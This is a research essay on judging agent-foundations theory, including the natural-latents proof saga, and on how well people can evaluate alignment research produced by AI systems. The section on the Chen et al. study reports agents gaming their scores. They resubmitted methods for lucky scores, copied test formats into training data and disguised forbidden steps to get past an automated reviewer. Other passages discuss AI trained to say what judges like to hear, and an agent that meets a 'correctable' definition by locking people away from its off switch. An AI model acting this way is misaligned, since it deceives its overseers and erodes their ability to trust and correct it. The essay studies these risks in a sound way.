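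Nate Soares of MIRI published his own review twelve days after the audit. He had hoped for a similar theory and had questioned Wentworth at length, including during a journey of about 36 hours. He liked Wentworth's intuitions but found the technical results oversold. He complained that one theorem about redundant information held only for infinitely many variables, so it implied nothing about a finite number of windows. Soares had done most of this work the year before, so he reached a similar view to the auditors' largely independently. He also had as much context as anyone outside the project, so a lack of context can't explain why the auditors were unimpressed.

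The 2025 paper answers part of the criticism. Its theorems apply to finite systems and allow for errors, and it states its assumptions precisely. But Alice and Bob still have to agree on how to divide the system, and the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, not that anyone can find it in a reasonable time.

### A $500 bounty

In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of a conjecture about two versions of their definition. Suppose a coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, and the coin is flipped in two runs of 1,000. Either run lets you estimate this bias to within about 3 percentage points, but the later decimal places remain unknown. The bias therefore fails the strict, *deterministic* version of redundancy, in which each part must nearly determine the latent's value. It nearly meets a looser, *stochastic* version, in which someone who has seen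 one run would learn little more about the bias from the other.

Rounding the bias might fix this. If you round too little, the remaining digits are still hard to recover, but if you round so much that you know only whether the bias is above one half, the two runs are no longer independent. A first run with 90 percent heads then suggests that the second will have about 90 percent too. The conjecture was that a good compromise always exists, meaning that any system that has a stochastic natural latent with a small error also has a deterministic one whose error is at most some fixed multiple of that.

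Outsiders can learn from a bounty like this exactly what the researchers have not proved and what would count as success. The bounty is weaker evidence about the conjecture itself. If nobody claims the money, the problem may be hard, or $500 may not be enough to interest the people who could solve it.

Wentworth and Lorell closed the bounty themselves that August with *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (∃ means "there exists"). They had spent most of four months on the problem and expected the result to underpin nearly all their later work on natural latents. Readers congratulated them. One who had been losing enthusiasm for the project called the result a meaningful step and proof that deeper progress was possible at all. Another summarized the theorem for a friend after reading only the introduction.

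*Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) describes how Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found a fatal flaw in the published proof. They had planned to try for the bounty but decided to study the proof instead, hoping to improve its bound. After about 20 hours they found the flaw in one step, and they spent several more days making sure of it. Wentworth and Lorell had believed that this step could increase the error only by a small multiple. With Lorell's help, Harwood and Gillen found cases in which the increase had no limit. They also found a bug in the software they were using to check these cases.

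By Goldman's standard, the congratulations were evidence that the proof was correct only if the readers had checked it closely enough to have a chance of catching the mistake. Two people who did check it found the flaw in about half a working week. They were studying the subject to gain experience with such proofs, and they did not need to share its inventors' intuitions. The bounty was for proving the conjecture, so their discovery did not qualify. A prize for finding errors would have rewarded work that outsiders had shown they could do.

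The later post *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* gives a version of the failed step that works with a different measure of error, but leaves open whether that measure is the right one for the theory. Meanwhile, Harwood and Gillen searched by computer for counterexamples to the original conjecture. In the worst case they found, the best deterministic latent had about 1.82 times the error of the best stochastic one. They took this as moderately strong evidence for the conjecture, but could not prove it.

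In May 2025, Wentworth and Lorell also offered "$500 + $500" for a companion problem about whether a system always has a largest quantity that each part nearly determines. A reader was still asking about progress on such quantities in August 2026.

### A proof that nobody had to understand

That month, Lorell announced a new proof of the first conjecture. He had spent about a month getting AI systems to write it in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step. Anyone who trusts this program only needs to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture. Another researcher had already written a formal statement by hand, and showed that Lorell's proof established it too.

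This is stronger evidence of correctness than the theory had in 2025, but it is weak evidence of significance. Lorell's proof shows that the deterministic error is at most 1,771 times the stochastic one, whereas the factor in the failed proof was 9. For two yes-or-no quantities, a "latent" that never changes has a total error of at most 1 bit, so the new guarantee is useful only if the stochastic error is below 1/1,771, or about 0.0006 bits. Readers soon posted improvements that lowered the factor to 96, which raises this threshold to about 0.01 bits. One of them also posted a formal argument that the factor can't be below 1.948, so the computer searches had apparently missed the worst cases.

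Lorell declined to write the proof out in ordinary prose, and hoped that a simpler proof would explain why the conjecture is true. Checking the proof in Lean can't show how important the result is. One reader who had worked on improving the result thought it wasn't particularly important to the wider theory, although a year earlier Wentworth and Lorell had expected to build nearly everything on it.

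### Evidence from neural networks

The theory's relevance depends on whether real minds form the concepts it describes. Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that different neural networks end up with similar internal representations, and that engineers can merge parts of separate networks. Earlier, in 2023, Jenner and colleagues found the evidence mixed. They cited work in which separately trained copies of one language model behaved differently on new tasks, and an experiment in which networks with the same design and training data learned different representations.

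Even strong agreement among networks would support the broad hypothesis more than it would support the mathematics. Most large networks learn from similar human-made data by similar methods, so they might share concepts for that reason alone. And if they share concepts because the world favors certain summaries, those summaries still might not be natural latents.

Wentworth and Lorell described the beginnings of a sharper test in their 2025 post on the conjecture. When a stochastic natural latent exists, the data contain three variables such that knowing any one makes the other two nearly independent. Researchers could look for such triples, calculate the quantity that the variables share, and predict that networks trained on the data will represent it. If networks predicted the data well without representing that quantity, this would count against the theory. A success would be the kind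 of advance prediction that Ngo asked Yudkowsky for, and it would concern AI systems rather than bacterial metabolism, Wentworth's earlier example.

### What the checking cost

The audit took three researchers and some of Wentworth's time. The researchers produced a long main text, an appendix and a separate document of proofs, but did not publish how many hours they spent. The *Natural abstractions* entry in an online survey of AI safety research estimates that the theory had the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers. A field this small is unlikely to get many audits on that scale. Jenner and colleagues wrote the first full proofs of Wentworth's two theorems, about a year and a half after he posted them. Wentworth had also written that he hoped a mathematician would clean up another result, but none had.

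Checking a single proof is much cheaper. Harwood and Gillen needed 20 hours to find the flaw. At $100 an hour, that would cost $2,000, less than 1 percent of the $258,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for Wentworth in 2025. That fund and the Long-Term Future Fund both helped pay for the natural latents paper, and either could afford to have someone check the main proofs of every theorist it supports.

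A broad audit costs more, but every donor can use it. One of the three auditors later reviewed the audit and stood by its criticisms, but was less sure that it had been very useful, partly because people had begun to discuss natural abstractions less. He had wanted to correct some newcomers' overly optimistic view of the theory's progress. He wished they had spent less effort on completeness and had said more plainly that Wentworth was far more optimistic about the theory than they were.

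## Judging conceptual research produced by AI systems

When Lorell had AI systems write his proof about natural latents, he already knew what he wanted them to prove. Many researchers hope that AI systems will soon do much more alignment work, including proposing theories. People would then have to decide which theories to accept before relying on them to make a more powerful system safe. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) compare people in this position to "a funding body evaluating the outputs from a research grant." As a funder in 2016, Open Philanthropy struggled to judge theory even though it could spend hours questioning the researchers who wrote it.

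### Wentworth's ignorant client

Wentworth had already argued that people who can't recognize expertise can't buy it, and he extended the argument to AI in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). The essay opens with a comic video in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains at length that this is impossible, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks that people who ask an AI to solve alignment will resemble this client, and that they will be limited more by their own ignorance than by any weakness in the AI.

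In Wentworth's main example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. The model only predicts what text would follow such a question on the internet. A colleague inspects the network and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their boss trusts the answer. But the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan is good. Wentworth expects at least 30 percent of the people who want to outsource alignment to notice this mistake, and he expects real mistakes to be subtler.

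Trial and error can't fix a failure that the client doesn't notice. Training an AI on human feedback has the same weakness, since people who can't tell expert reasoning from an imitation will reward both. Wentworth's remedy is for the client to learn more about alignment. He thinks even partial knowledge usually makes a client a better judge.

### Carlsmith on research that people can only think about

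The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a measurement, such as how often a model flatters its users, has improved. In "normal science," they also have to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what it shows, but further experiments or mathematics can correct them. In "conceptual research," they have no experiments or mathematics to correct them when they need a verdict, so they can only think and argue. His examples of conceptual research include philosophy and forecasts of the far future.

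Carlsmith's definition of conceptual research depends on how people judge an idea, not on how its author came up with it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but physicists could check its mathematics and predictions, so Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research. Some alignment research has become easier to test. Researchers could only reason about deceptive AI systems until they had models capable enough for experiments.

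Carlsmith worries most about conceptual research because people have a weak record of judging it. Philosophers still disagree about questions debated centuries ago, while physicists have settled many of theirs. Researchers also disagree about which existing alignment work is good. If a company promises an AI that does alignment research as well as the top experts, someone has to identify those experts, and Nguyen found no neutral way to do that on a cognitive island, a field where it takes expertise to recognize experts.

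Judges of AI research may also lose a kind of evidence they have about human researchers. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook can still consider its authors' reputations and how other physicists reviewed it. Carlsmith calls this *process-focused* evaluation, as opposed to *output-focused* evaluation, which examines the work itself. We often have good reason to believe that a human colleague is trying to find the right answer, but an AI may have learned to say what its judges like to hear, even if it has no plan to sabotage the research.

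Carlsmith counts mathematics as normal science, yet he lists logical induction among his examples of conceptual research. The difference between correctness and significance explains this. Mathematicians can reliably check the theorems about logical induction, but they have to use judgment to decide whether a market that no efficiently computable trader can exploit is a good model of reasoning.

He proposes to automate empirical research first and use it to find better ways of judging conceptual research. For example, researchers could write subtly bad philosophical arguments, find people who can't see the flaws, and test whether help from an AI improves their judgment. They could also keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialties can use the model to reproduce them.

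Researchers need an answer key for these experiments, but agent foundations has few undisputed answers beyond its theorems. Carlsmith replies that philosophers often agree on whether an objection is forceful even when they disagree about the larger question. That would be enough to test some of the skills involved. He is also cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI able to do conceptual alignment research without first making major conceptual advances themselves.

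### When checking is easier than producing

The usual reply to Wentworth is that people can check work they couldn't have produced. A reviewer of his post on LessWrong called this the main source of hope for outsourcing and complained that he had not fully engaged with it. The reviewer argued that if people mostly couldn't check such work, someone with a correct solution to alignment would have no more success convincing people than someone with a wrong one. Christiano had made a similar point against Yudkowsky.

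The principle clearly holds for some problems. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check the answer, 83 × 97. It also held for the flawed proof about natural latents, since Harwood and Gillen found the error in far less time than the authors had spent on the proof. But other readers had congratulated the authors without noticing the error, so a proof may go unchecked even when checking it is easier than writing it.

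Mistakes are easiest to check for when they are definite, such as an arithmetic error or an invalid step. A mistaken assumption that nobody wrote down is much harder to find. To judge whether a theory of idealized agents will help align a real system, a reviewer has to think of ways the theory might not apply, which may take much of the skill needed to write it.

Bowkis and colleagues think AI systems will make this worse even if none of them is secretly working against people. They focus on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically wrong. If developers train an AI to win reviewers' approval on such tasks, its remaining errors will tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

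Suppose people write 100 arguments, 20 of them flawed, and a reviewer catches 16 of the flawed ones. He accepts the other 84, and about 5 percent of those are flawed. Now suppose an AI trained on his verdicts writes 100 arguments and avoids every mistake he can catch, but 10 of them contain mistakes he can't catch. He would accept all 100 and think the research had improved, even though the share of flawed arguments among those he accepted had risen to 10 percent.

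More research by AI systems may not help an outsider, because systems that share training data and methods may share mistakes. Ten reports by copies of one model could be worth little more than one, like the opinions of followers who repeat their guru's views in Goldman's example. An AI may also make mistakes that human reviewers don't expect. For example, Bowkis and colleagues imagine one that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

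### Research with a score

A study by researchers connected with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows how much AI systems can do when success is measurable. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten known problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to retrain a small language model. Each attempt could use about half an hour of training on one graphics processor, and a search could last up to 48 hours.

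The agents tried to improve their model on three to five public tests at once. On each test, Chen and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8 achieves half of the possible improvement. The total was the geometric mean of a method's shares of the possible improvement on each test, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* shares. Shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 therefore give a total of 0, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on some tests and ignoring another. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified.

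For all ten problems, the top method also improved performance on a test the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further study worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they usually reduced bad behavior when an automated auditor questioned the models over several turns.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and averaged 2.5 years in the field. The ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. Chen and colleagues don't treat the human and agent results as directly comparable, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

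They found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it copied the format of a test into the training data or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the automated reviewer. The figure includes only the cheating that their monitor, also a Claude model, detected and confirmed.

These results are good evidence that AI systems can do useful alignment research when people know what to measure. Someone had already decided what counts as deception and written tests for it, and without that work an agent has nothing to improve against. Chen and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Neither Dewey nor Soares could have given an agent a score for how much a theory of logical uncertainty helps with safety.

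### Research judged by people who knew the question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research without such a score. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model for tables of data receives data of an unexpected kind. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and additional computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the result.

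The judges were unusually well informed, having spent months on the same questions. They gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews and many of the supporting materials so that others could check the verdicts.

The agents did the engineering without human help, apart from one software fault, and their early ideas resembled those of the original authors. But they gave up promising ideas after small, weak experiments. The agent working on data tables tried a few signals from inside the model and decided that no useful signal existed, a conclusion the judge called "a huge leap." A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same question had similar problems.

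The agents also had AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper. That reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it noticed many of the faults that the human judges later found. The agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of rethinking their projects.

Both papers were bad, so this doesn't establish that an AI can judge research it can't produce. If the reviewer rejects 95 percent of bad papers and 30 percent of good ones, a rejection has a likelihood ratio of about 3.2 in favor of the paper being bad. If it rejects everything, the ratio is 1 and a rejection is no evidence of a paper's quality. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell these cases apart. To do so, someone would have to give the same reviewer good papers as well.

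Two papers are a small sample, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test stronger models. Both questions were also empirical, so the judges could ask whether the experiments supported the conclusions. Judges of a purely conceptual paper would have less evidence to assess.

### What a proof checker certifies

Mathematicians can check AI research in a way that depends much less on a reviewer's skill. In February 2026, OpenAI published an AI model's attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), and noted that their correctness was "hard to establish without expert review." In August it released ten further results with proofs in Lean, the language Lorell used. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), the files had a "sorry" count of zero. Lean users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so a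 count of zero means no step was left out.

The October release was far larger. International Business Times reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI disclosed the number of problems, which helps readers allow for selection, but not the prompts. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, leaving 719, and revised fourteen others. About 42 percent of the main results had Lean versions.

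A Lean file contains definitions, a statement and a proof. Lean's checker confirms that the statement follows from the definitions and the accepted axioms. It would reject a proof that depended on a sign error, however persuasive the accompanying prose was.

As with Lorell's proof, someone still has to check that the formal statement means what its author claims. For example, subtraction of whole numbers in Lean normally stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this can prove a different theorem than they intended. Under the rules of Lean's *AI formalization leaderboard*, software verifies solutions automatically, but new problem statements go through a careful review.

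A faithful translation can still contain a bad definition. Suppose an AI defines a "correctable" agent as one that stops whenever someone presses its off switch, and proves that a certain design is correctable. An agent that locks everyone out of the room with the switch also fits the definition. The cryptography comparison that Karnofsky quoted in 2012 describes the same problem, where a proof of security is valid but uses the wrong definition of security.

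A theorem can also be vacuously true. If no agent can meet all of a theorem's conditions, any claim about "every agent that meets these conditions" is true. A reviewer can guard against this by asking for an example of an agent that meets the conditions, with a Lean proof that it does.

Even a theorem with good definitions may not matter. A Lean proof that logical inductors exist would spare readers from checking a long argument, but it would not answer nostalgebraist, who accepted the theorems but doubted that they identified good reasoning. OpenAI had an easier time showing that its results would matter if correct. One of its manuscripts claims to settle a question about operator algebras that has been open since the 1940s, so mathematicians had decided it was worth answering long before the AI tried. Researchers in agent foundations often disagree about whether a question is worth answering.

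Mathematicians also want to understand the results. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted called the release the start of a process and said people would need time to fit the work into existing mathematics (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems*, 2026).

### A test for agent foundations

None of these studies or releases tested whether AI systems can do conceptual work in agent foundations. Lorell's proof came closer because it is in that field, but people supplied both the definitions and the conjecture.

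Researchers could adapt the method of Kirgis and colleagues by giving an AI an unpublished question from the field and mixing its answer with human ones, without telling the judges which is which. They could choose some judges from agent foundations and others from mathematics or machine learning, and have each judge correctness, significance and relevance separately. They could also include papers with known flaws to test whether the judges can detect mistakes, as Carlsmith suggests for philosophy. The 2025 proof about natural latents would be a good model for one of these papers, because it contained a real error that several readers missed.

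Such a test would show how well the judges detect errors and whether insiders and outsiders value the same ideas. It could not show whose judgments of relevance are right, since nobody yet knows which theories will help align systems smarter than people.
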